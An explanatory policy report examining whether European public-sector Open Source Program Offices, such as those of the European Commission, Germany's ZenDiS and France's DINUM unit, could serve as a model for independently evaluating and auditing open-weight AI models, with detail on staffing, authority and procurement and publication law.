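# Whether government Open Source Program Offices could be a model for public evaluation and auditing of open-weight AI models

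## What are Open Source Program Offices and open-weight models, and why compare them?

An Open Source Program Office (OSPO) is a unit that helps an organisation, or a whole public sector, to use, buy, publish and collaborate on open source software. Such software has published source code and a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Several European governments have an OSPO, often under another name, and public bodies have begun to use downloaded models as well. Since both the software and the models are files that anyone can obtain, OSPOs might serve as a pattern for a public body that inspects the models.

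### From company offices to government offices

*Public Sector Open Source Program Offices* (Linåker, Nummelin Carlberg and O'Riordan, 2026), the main study of the government offices, traces the idea to Sun Microsystems, Hewlett-Packard, Intel and Google in the early 2000s. A company that builds its products on other people's code has to comply with the licences, so a company OSPO usually has a compliance engineer and a lawyer, as well as people who set strategy and deal with outside developers. More than 30% of Fortune 100 companies now have an OSPO.

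Governments began adopting the idea in earnest in about 2017, when Italy founded Developers Italia, which supports administrations at every level. Paris created its office in 2018, in the city's IT department. The European Commission followed in 2020, as its own open source strategy had recommended, and France in 2021, after an official report called for a national office. Germany founded its Centre for Digital Sovereignty, known as ZenDiS, in 2022. Horstmann, in a written statement to the German parliament, describes it as a service centre that helps administrations buy, share and run open source software. Some of this work predates the OSPO label. Danish municipalities, for example, have shared software through an association called OS2 since 2012. Linåker and colleagues found 23 offices in spring 2023, but thought their list was incomplete because many such units do not call themselves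 OSPOs.

OpenForum Europe (2022), a policy organisation that works on open source, defines the public OSPO as a construct that "supports and accelerates the consumption, creation, and application of Open Source software". In *How to Build an Open-Source Program Office*, an Inter-American Development Bank guide, Emendabili, Sandoval Hernandez and colleagues (2026) similarly say the office should set rules, lower friction and build capacity so that agencies can use and publish software safely. Fermigier (2024), in *The Two Faces of a Public-Sector OSPO*, adds external duties, such as working with developer communities and other governments' offices. His list is about as broad as these descriptions get, and it includes making sure that software meets security requirements. However, the OSPO is meant to do this by coordinating with security agencies, and the list doesn't include having its own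 staff look for flaws.

### What a ministry gets when it downloads a model

Suppose a ministry wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about housing benefit. It would rather not send citizens' questions to a company abroad, so it picks a model it can download and run on its own servers.

The ministry mainly receives the model's weights. These are the numbers, usually billions of them, that the model learned in training. Together with a small amount of code, they determine what the model does. *AI openness*, an article from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, sorts the parts of a model into code, documentation and data, and counts the weights as data. A developer can release or withhold each part separately. The ministry will typically find the weights, the code needed to run them, a licence, and a model card, which is the developer's own description of the model.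 The training data and training code are typically missing.

A public evaluator that has a model's weights can copy the model, adjust it by further training, and test it with thousands of questions without the developer's knowledge. It also has white-box access, meaning it can examine the weights and the calculations inside the model as well as the answers. The developer cannot switch the model off during the evaluation. The OECD lists this same lack of control as a risk, because developers who release weights effectively lose control over their use.

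The gaps matter more for an inspector than for a user. In *Europe and Open Source AI*, Baker (2026) argues that a government that adopts a model a company developed in private, even if it hosts the model itself, does not acquire knowledge of the decisions that went into the model, including the training data. It also does not acquire the experience needed to steer or maintain the model, or provenance, auditability and reproducibility. Baker co-founded the Mozilla project, which makes the Firefox browser, and writes as an advocate of open source. She does not conclude that governments should avoid such models, but she thinks they need an exit plan, and that some services, such as national security, might require understanding every aspect of the model.

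"Open-weight" does not mean "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written one for AI. It asks for the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for others to study and change the system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with this definition and found that none included the required information about the data. More complete releases exist. Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that published weights, data and training code, and the European Commission's *Annexes to the Communication on European Tech Sovereignty* (2026) describe OpenEuroLLM, a project with €20 million in EU funding that is to publish its training data sets and pipelines. But a ministry that picks a popular model will probably get little beyond the weights.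 Developers also have some reason to blur the difference. *Open and European language models* (2026), written by the Dutch research organisation TNO for its government, notes that providers largely decide for themselves what to call their models, and that some practise "open washing" by advertising the open parts while keeping back what a scientist or a lawyer would need.

### Support, evaluation and audit

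There are several ways of helping the ministry with its chatbot, and people easily run them together.

OSPOs now provide support. An adviser could confirm that the model's licence permits use in a public service, put the ministry in touch with other agencies that run the same model, and help it write a tender for a firm to host the system. The ministry would then know that it may use the model and how to do so, but not whether the chatbot gives correct information about housing benefit.

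An evaluation is a test of what a model can do and how it behaves. For example, *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models for use in German public administration. Dalerci and colleagues work at the Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned federal printing company, not at ZenDiS. The performance tests had models summarise texts, answer questions and extract topics, all in German and partly with data built to resemble administrative work. Under what it calls governance, the paper measured how often models make things up, how much energy they use, how transparent the provider is, and how the models respond on constitutional values and party positions. No model came first on everything, and larger models were not reliably better.

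Our imaginary ministry could use these results to draw up a shortlist, which would improve on current practice. Dalerci and colleagues write, based on their own dealings with public bodies in Germany rather than a survey, that these bodies often choose a model because of press coverage or because it is German. But the benchmark covers only language models, not complete systems, so it cannot show how the ministry's chatbot will perform once it is connected to the benefit regulations. It also doesn't define what score is high enough. And a test only reveals behaviour that it provokes. A model with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, could do well on all ten of the benchmark's data sets.

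An audit examines something against stated criteria and ends in a reasoned opinion on whether it meets them. For the chatbot, the criteria might be that the files match those the developer published, that the error rate on a fixed set of benefit questions stays below a limit, and that the developer's documentation is accurate. The auditor would use evaluations as evidence, along with documents and perhaps interviews, and would then sign a conclusion that the ministry could show to parliament or a court. This opinion is worth little unless the auditor is a third party who is neither the developer nor a customer and has no stake in the result. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the normal role of an OSPO. Linåker and colleagues call the OSPO a "change agent" that helps organisations get over their fears of openness, and an office with that task has a preference about the outcome.

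Part of the confusion comes from the OSPOs' own vocabulary. The TODO Group, an industry network of such offices, lists "compliance and auditing" among their possible duties, and Linåker and colleagues report "regular audits" in city governments. In both cases the word appears alongside licence compliance. The city offices keep inventories of their software and monitor its licences. This work is useful, but it is hardly auditing in the stricter sense, and doing it well does not show that an office could audit a chatbot.

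### Why the comparison is tempting, and where it may fail

In a footnote to *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), the European Commission justifies its preference for open source partly by arguing that public source code allows independent inspection, audit and the detection of vulnerabilities. The OECD makes nearly the same argument for models, saying that open weights let independent experts evaluate risks, biases and vulnerabilities. In both cases, inspectors can begin without negotiating access with the maker, as they would have to for a closed model.

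The scarcity of expertise in both fields may be the better argument for comparing them. Public bodies have outsourced their technical work for decades, and Linåker and colleagues say this has left them generally short of software engineering skills, with small municipalities worst off. OSPOs are one response, in which a few specialists write guidance and maintain catalogues that hundreds of agencies use. Open-weight models probably make the shortage worse. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) points out that open models, unlike earlier open source software, take substantial data and computing power to train, adapt and deploy, which only a few actors can supply. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 18% named difficulty in evaluating or comparing models as a challenge, and 22% named a lack of specialised support. A town hall is unlikely to find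 this easier than developers in general do.

Sharing the work also makes sense because agencies often use the same models. Every copy of a release contains the same weights, so if an inspector finds a defect in the weights the housing ministry downloaded, the tax office's copy has it too. Usage seems concentrated enough for this to matter. In August 2026, by Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, were open-weight, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. Sharing has a limit, though, because two agencies that run identical weights with different instructions and documents can get different behaviour.

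Two differences could invalidate the comparison. The first is that weights are harder to inspect than source code. Programmers write source code in languages that other programmers can read, so a reviewer can find a faulty line and propose a correction. Training sets weights automatically, and an inspector who opens the file sees a very long table of numbers. The ministry could have all of its chatbot's weights and still be unable to find the ones behind a wrong answer about housing benefit. The Commission's footnote is about source code, so extending it to weights would need a separate argument.

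Open-weight models also differ from open source software in their licences. OSPOs have built much of their legal skill on a limited set of standard licences that all grant the same basic freedoms. Model developers sometimes write their own terms, which may restrict how people use a model even if it is free to download. Whether a model counts as open source also matters legally, because the EU's AI Act exempts free and open source models from some of its duties. An OSPO that is good at software licences would still have to learn how to handle these less standardised terms.

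### Who has proposed it

The idea that OSPOs should inspect models is mostly implicit in the literature. Baker's paper comes closest to proposing it outright, in a single sentence. She wants "an appropriate entity" to give guidance so that systems claiming the AI Act's open source exemptions meet published criteria, and she suggests "perhaps" the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, "and/or" the Commission's OSPO network. This would give the offices a say in whether a model deserves to be called open source, but it wouldn't require anyone to test how the model behaves.

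The Commission's own plans focus more on software. Slides by Dorel (2026) on the new Open Source Strategy include plans to strengthen the Commission's OSPO and the network of public-sector offices. Open Future's *Beyond Open Source* (2026) reports that Article 44 of the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission published on 3 June 2026, would create a network of OSPOs to help carry out the Act's open source provisions. Open Future, which campaigns for digital commons, argues that the strategy is too narrow for AI because code is only one of the things that go into a model. It calls for public action on data, computing power and the governance of models, but does not ask OSPOs to evaluate anything. The Commission's indicators include the number of solutions assessed under a "voluntary EU assessment framework for open source", but do not specify whether a model would count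 as a solution.

Company OSPOs have moved further into AI. The TODO Group's *How Do Open Source Program Offices Make OSS and AI Work?* (2025) summarises a panel at which practitioners discussed whether OSPOs should become "Open Source AI Offices". GitHub's OSPO now asks whether a planned release involves AI, and considers the licences of models, data sets and weights. Cisco's checks whether a licence covers both code and data, and triggers an assessment by a separate responsible-AI team. So even where the OSPO has taken on AI, it deals with licences and refers questions about behaviour to colleagues, much as Fermigier's public office refers security to the security agencies. In self-assessments cited at the panel, 79% of organisations with an OSPO considered themselves effective at managing the risks of generative AI, up from 65% a year earlier.

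Others have asked governments for something like inspection without proposing that an OSPO do it. BSA (2026), a software industry association, wants official guidance on how to evaluate an open model's origin and verify that nobody has tampered with it. The NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications policy, recommended in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that the federal government build the capacity to monitor the risks of such models, with compulsory audits where appropriate.

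Linåker and colleagues, who know the European offices well, expect OSPOs to widen their scope beyond software to areas such as data, standards and hardware. They list how the offices would have to adapt to open source AI as a question for future research.

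## How are European government OSPOs staffed, funded and given authority?

Nearly all the published detail about how these offices work comes from Linåker and colleagues. From the 23 offices on their 2023 list, they chose 12 that differed in level of government, region of Europe, goals, size and age. They later added four more to compare offices of the same kind. Because this sampling was purposive, it shows how varied the offices are but not how common each arrangement is. They held 17 interviews of about an hour each with 18 people, most of whom were in charge of their office. They then presented their findings to two focus groups. They invited ten people to each, but only seven came to the first and three to the second.

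This account mostly reflects the offices' own views. Interviewees could correct or withdraw what they had said, and they reviewed the full report before publication. The European Commission's digital services department, which hosts one of the offices in the sample, commissioned the original report and helped choose the cases. Linåker and colleagues disclose all of this. It probably does not distort facts such as who pays for an office, but it matters more for claims about an office's usefulness, which they did not measure. They warn against generalising from so few cases and say that their list of office types is neither universal nor complete.

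### Six types of office

Linåker and colleagues sort the 16 cases into six types. In the table, the sponsor is the more senior person or body that backs the office. Sizes are in full-time equivalents (FTE), each equal to the work of one full-time employee.

| Type | Cases | Host | Funding | Sponsor | Size (FTE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National government | France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg | Ministry or agency in charge of digital government | Host's budget | Senior management | 3–70 |
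| Institution-centred | European Commission, French employment service, Dutch tax administration | The institution's IT department | Host's budget | Senior management | 2–4 |
| Local government | Paris, Bratislava, Ventspils (Latvia) | City department for IT or digital services | Host's budget | Senior management or local politicians | 3–30 |
| Association-based | OS2 (Denmark), VNG (Netherlands), Open Cities (Czech Republic) | Association of public bodies | Membership fees | Members, through a general council | 1–10 |
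| Academic | Trinity College Dublin, Lero (Ireland) | University or research centre | Host's budget | Senior management | 2–10 |
| Civil-society body | Code for Romania | Independent non-profit | Grants, donations and sponsorship | Individual members, through a general council | 25 |

The size ranges are only approximate. The Paris office had one person in an IT department of about 550, and the Dutch tax administration's office had one person, with room for four more, in an IT department of about 3,500 developers. Both are below the minimum for their type. The national maximum of 70 seems to be based on Germany's plan to grow to 67 people rather than on its staff at the time.

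The larger offices have more staff because they build and run software. Bratislava's 16 full-time and roughly ten part-time employees make up the city's whole digital services department, including its developers. An office that mainly gives advice usually has one to four people, with skills in management, law and community work. Some can also call on other specialists. The Dutch tax office brings in lawyers, security officers and IT architects when it needs them, and Open Cities has six volunteers who specialise in cybersecurity. But none of the six types of office typically has testers on its staff.

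Most offices are funded from their host's budget, so the host can shrink them on its own. Associations spread that risk. OS2, to which 80 of Denmark's 98 municipalities belonged, pays a secretariat of four from membership fees, and the members that use a particular program pay separately for its development. But this arrangement depends on enough members joining in. About 15 Dutch municipalities were covering a third of the development costs of Signalen, a program that began in Amsterdam, while Amsterdam paid the rest. Signalen was estimated to need 30 to 40 contributors to last. An association could pay for the inspection of AI models in the same way, though its members would also use the models it inspected.

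The figures are probably older than the paper, which appeared in March 2026. Linåker was already presenting the results in May 2025, and the staff numbers are undated.

### What the offices do

Linåker and colleagues compare the offices on nine responsibilities. The grouping in the second column of this table is ours and separates helping public bodies with open source software, publishing software, and examining software.

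| Responsibility | Mainly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Helping | National offices turn laws and policies into guidance for agencies |
| Use and adoption | Helping, with some examining | Italy's office publishes guidelines for judging software on technical quality and cost |
| Development and release | Publishing | Germany's office runs a site where agencies share their code |
| Choosing and monitoring licences | Helping and examining | Germany's office keeps a list of recognised licences |
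| Running key applications | Publishing | Paris maintains Lutece, a platform for online city services with about 500 plugins |
| Sharing code internally ("inner source") | Publishing | The Commission lets staff see and improve other teams' code |
| Metrics and follow-up | Examining, but of the office's own results | Bratislava tracks residents' satisfaction with its online services |
| Relations with outside developers | Helping | Italy's office coordinates a community of over 10,000 people |
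| Training | Helping | Open Cities holds workshops on law and procurement |

When these offices examine software, they mostly check its licences. Germany's office requires everything in its catalogue to have a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of components with their versions and licences, so that it can check compliance automatically. The Commission scans code for licences before publishing it. It has component lists for individual projects, but these do not cover everything the projects depend on, and no list covers the whole Commission.

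Some offices also look at software quality and security. Institution-centred offices support an intake process for new software that may include vulnerability scans, project health checks and periodic expert reviews. Every year, Ventspils surveys the open source software it uses, alternating between internal and external auditors. The Commission also runs periodic audits, but it does so to find old code that it could publish.

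A licence scan looks for known licences and a vulnerability scan looks for known flaws, but neither checks whether a program does its job properly. For the housing ministry's chatbot, the equivalent would be confirming the model's licence, recording the installed version, and looking up any reported problems with it. An expert review could go further, but the study gives few details about what such reviews involve.

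The office that examines software also usually works for the organisation that uses it. Paris, for example, inventories the software components it runs so that it can react quickly when one turns out to be vulnerable. Germany's office is closer to a third party because it checks catalogue entries for other agencies, but it also develops its own software. OS2 tries to have code checked by people who didn't write it, which is a basic form of independence, but Linåker and colleagues note that associations sometimes have to leave both writing and checking to one trusted supplier.

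### What authority they have

OSPOs can rarely compel anyone to act. Linåker and colleagues describe the national offices as mediators between lawmakers and agencies. In France, Italy and Germany, laws or coalition agreements direct public bodies to consider open source software, and the office helps them do so with guidelines, templates, catalogues and, when staff have time, direct advice. The clearest exception is that an office can set conditions for using its own services, as Germany's does when it requires an SBOM for a catalogue entry. An agency that dislikes the condition can presumably keep using the software without listing it.

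In Bratislava, other departments make the city's purchasing decisions. They are more conservative and risk-averse than the open source office, which has to win them over with a business case. This is difficult partly because some of the benefits the office sees in open source are hard to put a price on. At the Dutch tax administration, the open source specialist told the researchers that colleagues believed they used no open source, although 80 or 90% of the development process relied on it. The specialist thought a formal policy would help settle such arguments.

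Some public bodies have firmer powers over software, but they are not necessarily OSPOs. Emendabili and colleagues report that software in Uruguay is open by default and that agencies must justify any exception to the national digital government agency, AGESIC. AGESIC has no formal OSPO. France has an OSPO inside an agency with real powers, so it is a useful case for seeing whether the authority lies with the OSPO or the agency.

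### The French free software unit

In 2021 France's civil service ministry announced a team to promote free software and coordinate work on it across government, and a council of administrations and outside specialists to advise on the plan. The team belongs to DINUM, the government's interministerial digital directorate, and DINUM's *Présentation du site code.gouv.fr* describes it as the directorate's OSPO. It helps agencies use free software and publish their own code, and runs BlueHats, a network of civil servants interested in both. Linåker and colleagues counted three people on the team. The team saw value in analysing data on how agencies used open source, but lacked the resources to do so systematically.

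DINUM as a whole is much larger and more powerful. Its director, Stéphanie Schaer, testified under oath in April 2026 that it had 250 staff and a budget of about €55 million (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 25*, 2026). A ministry needs DINUM's approval to launch an IT project above a cost threshold, which had recently risen from €9 million to €15 million. A lower threshold of €2 million a year applied to software that ministries rent as an online service. DINUM consults the national cybersecurity agency and the budget directorate before it decides, and it publishes its opinions, of which there are about 20 a year.

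Schaer called these reviews audits, and DINUM can use them to reject a project. However, they mainly check whether the project follows government policy, for example on cloud hosting, and whether it is secure and affordable. They also leave large gaps. Ministries still do their own buying, and classified systems are outside DINUM's remit. Schaer gave that limit as the reason she could not comment when the chair of the inquiry asked about the finance ministry's reported approach to Palantir, an American data-analysis company, on behalf of its financial intelligence unit. A ministry that downloaded a free model and ran it on servers it already owned might well spend too little to need DINUM's approval.

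There is some dispute about whether France still has a working OSPO. CNLL's *European open source strategy* (2026), a press release from the association of French open source companies, describes the "effective dismantling" of the free software unit in early 2024. The CNLL demands that the government reinstate the unit with adequate resources so that France can participate fully in the proposed EU network of OSPOs. The release does not say how many people left or what the unit stopped doing. The CNLL also has an interest in reinstatement, because it represents more than 200 companies that would probably gain from a stronger unit.

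The unit did not disappear. Guerry (2024) spoke on behalf of DINUM's free software unit at a software conference that October, in a talk titled *From LibreOffice to « La Suite »*. Emendabili and colleagues interviewed him in November 2025 and still described the unit as France's OSPO. But the unit could still have lost most of its three-person team. The government does not seem to have answered the CNLL publicly. The unit probably lost people or influence in 2024 but survived formally and to some extent in practice. The national audit court also found the objectives for promoting free software still unsatisfactory, according to an August 2024 headline in *Institutions*, a news index from the French free software association April.

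Meanwhile, DINUM was putting more effort into its own software. Schaer told the inquiry that Tchap, the state's messaging service, had more than 400,000 regular users, which she credited to three years of strengthening the teams that contribute to its shared open source code. DINUM's own open source work may therefore have grown while the unit that advised others on open source weakened. In May 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that DINUM would become an AI and digital authority called Ariane.

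### Germany's Centre for Digital Sovereignty

Germany created its office, ZenDiS, out of concern about its dependence on a few IT companies. In a 2019 study, the federal government warned that this dependence raised costs and reduced the state's autonomy. Federal and state IT officials made the same case, and the next coalition agreement presented open source as part of the solution. ZenDiS has existed under the interior ministry since late 2022, with the aim of making the German states co-owners. When Linåker and colleagues described it, ZenDiS had a small team and hoped to reach 67 people "in the near future". That figure is an early target and may not match the current staff.

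ZenDiS planned to be so much larger than the French unit because it manages the development of a product, openDesk, a suite for civil servants that combines existing open source programs for video calls, chat, file sharing and documents. When it improves one of these programs, it passes the changes back to the original developers. It also runs the code-sharing site and the catalogue, partly because an agency in one part of Germany often does not know what an agency in another part has built, as its policy officer told the researchers.

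Because ZenDiS provides openDesk, an office software suite, it has engineers, which most advisory offices lack, but it also has a product to sell. If ministries asked it to assess rival office software, it would be judging a competitor. The same conflict of interest would arise if ZenDiS added an AI model to openDesk and then had to inspect competing models.

The German agency's influence over what other agencies buy remains indirect. In June 2024 it published a report urging the government to give free software priority in a reform of procurement law, according to April's *Une agence gouvernementale allemande appelle à une priorité au logiciel libre*. This suggests that it cannot impose such a priority itself.

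Schaer told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that Germany and France, later joined by the Netherlands, had been funding shared components for office software. In late 2025 this work led to a European consortium for digital commons, with Italy and Luxembourg as the other founding members. Like openDesk, the consortium develops software, and its priorities for 2026 were an operating system for office computers and a search tool that works across different programs.

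### The European Commission's OSPO

The Commission's office is the best argument for a small team. It had about three full-time-equivalent staff in the digital services department when Linåker and colleagues studied it. Its job is to carry out a strategy that the College of Commissioners, the Commission's political leadership, endorsed in 2020. Miguel Diez Blanco of the OSPO listed the strategy's ten actions in the slides for the Open Source Observatory's *Webinar on OSPOs* (2025). They included creating the office, promoting code sharing between departments, training staff, recruiting experts and ensuring security.

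Diez Blanco reported that by May 2025 more than 30% of the Commission's internal code repositories were open to colleagues in other departments, three times the share in 2021. The target was to add 5% a year until the figure reached 90%, which would take until about 2037 if that means percentage points. He also reported that developers had started to reuse each other's code, that outsiders had begun to contribute, and that the Commission's software was becoming more secure. The slides include no figures to support the security claim, nor the number of people working in the office at the time.

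One of the ten actions, the office's "open source labs", resembles evaluation. In each lab, the Commission provides servers and a procedure for trying out a program. The office had launched three, for a video-call tool, a set of encrypted office programs and a discussion forum. Linåker and colleagues explain that such test environments let staff assess open source alternatives within a cautious IT culture. A lab for downloaded models would be easy to add, and the housing ministry would probably welcome one. But labs exist to let a department find out whether it likes a program, and nobody has to set criteria in advance or sign an opinion at the end.

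These results came from a legal decision as well as persuasion. The Commission shortened the approval process for publishing code and expressly allowed departments to contribute to outside projects, so three people could tell hundreds of developers that they were allowed to do these things. The office's authority thus came from the Commission's decision, and it was mostly authority to remove obstacles. An office that inspected AI models would sometimes need to tell a department not to use a model it had already chosen, and the Commission's experience doesn't show whether three people could do that.

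### Why some offices last

Linåker and colleagues could only interview offices that existed, so their study cannot show how surviving offices differ from those that closed. They report that long-term funding is a common worry, and that offices value usage figures partly because the figures help justify the next budget. Earlier research they cite found that political commitment to open source can fade when the government or the public debate changes.

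Practitioners tend to give a similar explanation. Lucy Harris of the Digital Public Goods Alliance, an organisation that promotes shared open technology, told Emendabili and colleagues that an OSPO needs high-level leadership to carry out its mandate and a network of supporters inside government to keep going when political backing is thin. Guerry said that the French unit began when technical expertise within the team met political will from above. His account would fit a decline after political attention moved elsewhere, but nothing he told Emendabili and colleagues confirms it.

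Having users who depend on the office may matter at least as much. The oldest government cases in the sample are the digital centre in Ventspils, founded in 2003, and OS2, founded in 2012. The first runs the city's data centre and hosts services for neighbouring municipalities, and OS2 looks after about 25 programs that its members use. Closing either would cause immediate trouble for people outside it, whereas closing a unit that writes guidelines would not. The Commission's OSPO is a counterexample, since it mostly advises and supports others and has lasted since 2020. However, it has had a formal strategy behind it, and the Commission planned another for 2026 to 2030. With so few cases and no study of failures, this is at most an informed guess.

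On this reading, a model inspection office would start in a weak position, because its reports would be more like guidelines than a data centre. It would also struggle to use one of the funding methods that Emendabili and colleagues describe, in which an OSPO replaces overpriced proprietary systems and reinvests the savings. An inspection that advises against using a model may prevent a great deal of harm without producing savings that can be budgeted. A law requiring agencies to obtain inspections would make them depend on the office in a sense, but no OSPO in the study has had that kind of protection.

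Linåker and colleagues say that an OSPO would ideally fade away as its organisation learns to handle open source for itself, although they do not expect this to happen in the public sector soon. A government could not plan for an inspection office to fade away in the same way. Even if agencies became very good at using models, they could still need someone else to check each new release, because its weights would be different.

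## What do European open source procurement and publication rules require, and would they reach a downloaded model?

OSPOs can rarely compel another public body to do anything, but laws on buying and publishing software sometimes can. If those laws also covered downloaded models, an office with no powers of its own could still use them to obtain documents or test results. *Advancing Digital Government through Open Source Indicators* (Linåker and Muto, 2025) compares policies in 16 countries that do well in digital government rankings. Most have policies on both the software that public bodies acquire and the software they release. A downloaded model fits neither case well, because a ministry acquires it without buying it and the organisation that released it is usually a private company, often outside Europe.

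### How the national rules work

Suppose the housing ministry needs ordinary software, such as a system for processing benefit applications. In Italy, Article 68 of the Digital Administration Code requires the ministry to compare its options before it acquires anything. It can commission new software, reuse another administration's program, adopt open source software, rent a cloud service, buy a proprietary licence, or combine these. It must compare total cost (including maintenance), the use of open formats and interfaces, and suppliers' guarantees on security, data protection and service. The ministry may buy a proprietary licence only if it can explain why neither existing public software nor open source software meets its needs.

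The Italian rule therefore lets the ministry choose but requires it to record its reasons, which a losing bidder could try to challenge. Under Article 69, a ministry that owns software a firm built to its specifications must publish the source code under an open licence, with exceptions for matters such as defence and public security. It must also secure the necessary rights when it commissions the work, unless that would cost too much. A ministry that forgets to ask for those rights in the contract may have nothing to publish.

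France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 is much weaker. Article 16 tells administrations to "encourage" the use of free software and open formats when they develop, buy or use information systems. They don't have to compare options or justify buying proprietary software, so it would be hard to show that one had broken the rule. A stronger law has required French universities to give free software priority since 2013, but the CNLL argues that public bodies have never fully applied either law.

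Germany amended its E-Government Act in 2024 so that federal authorities should give priority to open source when they acquire new software. In German administrative law, "should" is stronger than "encourage", because an authority needs a good reason to depart from it in an ordinary case. But the act doesn't bind local governments and, unlike the Italian code, doesn't require a step-by-step comparison.

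Switzerland's main rule is a federal law, in force since 2024, that requires authorities to publish the source code of software they develop or commission, unless security or other people's rights prevent it. Anyone may then use and adapt the code without paying a licence fee. A ministry could still buy a proprietary system off the shelf, but if it hired a firm to write a new one, it would normally have to publish the code.

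### Whether public bodies follow the rules

Linåker and Muto say there is limited measurement of how governments use open source, and international rankings of digital government include only a few narrow indicators of it. Most of the evidence Linåker and Muto could report comes from earlier research on whether policies had an effect.

That research gives some reason to doubt that soft rules work. A study by van Loon and Toshkov, which Linåker and Muto cite, found that national laws recommending open source had little effect on local government where local leaders weren't interested. Soft rules are still common. A survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, counted 669 open source policies in 69 countries. The procurement policies were evenly split between advisory and mandatory, and the advisory share had been growing since 2013.

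France is the most disputed case. The CNLL considers the 2016 law a failure, citing the national health data platform, which ran on Microsoft's cloud, and the education ministry's large contracts with foreign software companies. But Linåker and Muto cite a study of a French policy favouring open source in procurement, which found a significant increase in contributions to open source projects from France and growth in IT start-ups. Both could easily be right, because a policy can help a country's programmers without changing what its ministries buy. A duty to inspect models would depend on how ministries behave, and the CNLL's examples of that are discouraging. However, a trade association chose those examples, and they don't show what share of purchases ignored the law.

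The European Commission reports similar difficulties, based on an evaluation of its 2020 strategy and a public call for evidence. EU bodies and national administrations publish code unevenly, have too little legal and practical guidance, and still depend on proprietary products in strategic areas.

To improve the evidence, Linåker and Muto propose thirteen areas in which international rankings could measure governments, some covering the design of policies and incentives and others covering implementation and support. They derived the areas from the policies, OSPOs, guidelines and catalogues they found in the 16 countries, so rankings based on them would probably measure what a government has set up better than what its ministries buy.

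The European Commission has fourteen indicators for the new EU Open Source Strategy. One counts the public authorities that have used its guidance on procurement, migration or evaluation. Another counts the EU digital funding calls that cover open source or "open models". None directly counts the purchases in which an authority compared an open source option, although a planned "readiness scoreboard" might include a similar count. An inspection office would also be tempted to count guidance documents, because they are much easier to count than the models agencies run.

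### Catalogues, description files and component lists

Publication rules only save money if other agencies can find the software, so Italy and Germany, among others, maintain public catalogues. The European Commission launched one for the whole EU in March 2025 and reports that it listed 1,047 solutions by May 2026. The EU catalogue draws on eleven national catalogues and the Commission's own code platform, and also has some individual entries.

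Much of this can run automatically. In Italy, developers put a text file called publiccode.yml next to their code. It lists the program's name, purpose, licence, stage of development and maintainer. A crawler visits the registered code collections, reads these files and updates the catalogue. A ministry can then see whether a maintenance contract is about to end before it decides to rely on the program. The file takes a developer perhaps an hour to write, which helps to explain why the format has spread beyond Italy.

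SBOMs are most useful once a program is running. When researchers announce a flaw in version 2.1 of a widely used component, an agency with good SBOMs can search them and find every affected system the same day. The SBOMs that Germany's ZenDiS already requires for licence checks could also be used this way.

The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets EU security rules for digital products, will make these lists more common by requiring manufacturers to produce SBOMs. Manufacturers don't have to publish them, but the European Commission notes that market surveillance authorities can request them. The Commission plans to use such data, with help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, to identify the open source components Europe depends on most. The power to request SBOMs is a useful precedent for models because the law grants it whether or not the authority has bought the product.

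A catalogue could help with the ministry's chatbot by recording which agencies run which release of a model, under what licence and for what purpose. If the tax office discovered that a release gave wrong answers in some circumstances, the housing ministry would hear about it. That alone would probably justify keeping the catalogue. An SBOM for the chatbot could name the model as a component, but it would not show what the model had learned. A full component list for a model would also have to cover its training data.

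The existing catalogues, however, mainly collect software that public bodies have developed or chosen to share. The European Commission also supports a platform that catalogues models and data sets, but these come mostly from EU-funded research. A ministry that picks one of the most popular Chinese or American models would probably not find it in either. Someone would have to build a catalogue of the models agencies use, regardless of who developed them.

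### What the June 2026 package would change

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), or CADA, contains a chapter of four articles on open source. The chapter would apply across the EU, but its demands are modest:

- Article 41 would have the EU and its member states "take the necessary measures to encourage" public bodies to use open standards and open source components when they build their cloud and AI systems. Public bodies could take account of functions, security, total cost and other justified criteria.
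- Article 42 applies when a public body decides to release software it owns under an open source licence. It would then have to use a catalogue connected to the EU catalogue.
- Article 43 would require the Commission to maintain the EU catalogue, which it already does.
- Article 44 would create a network of OSPOs that meets at least twice a year. Offices could apply to join, exchange experience on licensing, security and procurement, and help write non-binding guidance.

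Nothing in this list would require anybody to test software, let alone a model, or even to compare options. Recital 84, an introductory paragraph of the proposal, refers to an obligation "to conduct an open-source assessment", but Articles 41 to 44 contain no such obligation. A recital can help a court interpret a law, but it doesn't create a duty that the articles leave out. The CNLL reports that a draft circulating in late May was considerably stronger, so the phrase may be left over from that draft.

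CADA is still a proposal. The European Parliament's summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act*, explains that Parliament decides on an equal footing with the Council, which represents the member states. Most of the text could therefore change. Even after adoption, the European Commission would give public bodies a year before the rules apply.

Open source advocates disagree about how good the package is. The CNLL calls the chapter soft law and objects that none of the four articles creates an enforceable duty to buy open source software or to publish code. It notes that "encourage" is the verb French law has used since 2016, and that Article 42 excludes software whose rights stay with the contractor, an arrangement common in European public contracts. But it welcomes the OSPO network, which it had demanded since at least 2021.

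Gates, Givropoulou and Karhu (2026) are much more positive in *How the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package Finally Puts Open Source to the Test*, calling the package a landmark. They work at OpenForum Europe, which has campaigned for such a policy for 23 years. They think it matters that the Commission now treats dependence on proprietary software as a strategic weakness and has set a target of 30 million users of open source collaboration tools by 2030. Their main worry is that the strategy's estimated budget of about €2 billion over seven years may not cover maintenance along with everything else.

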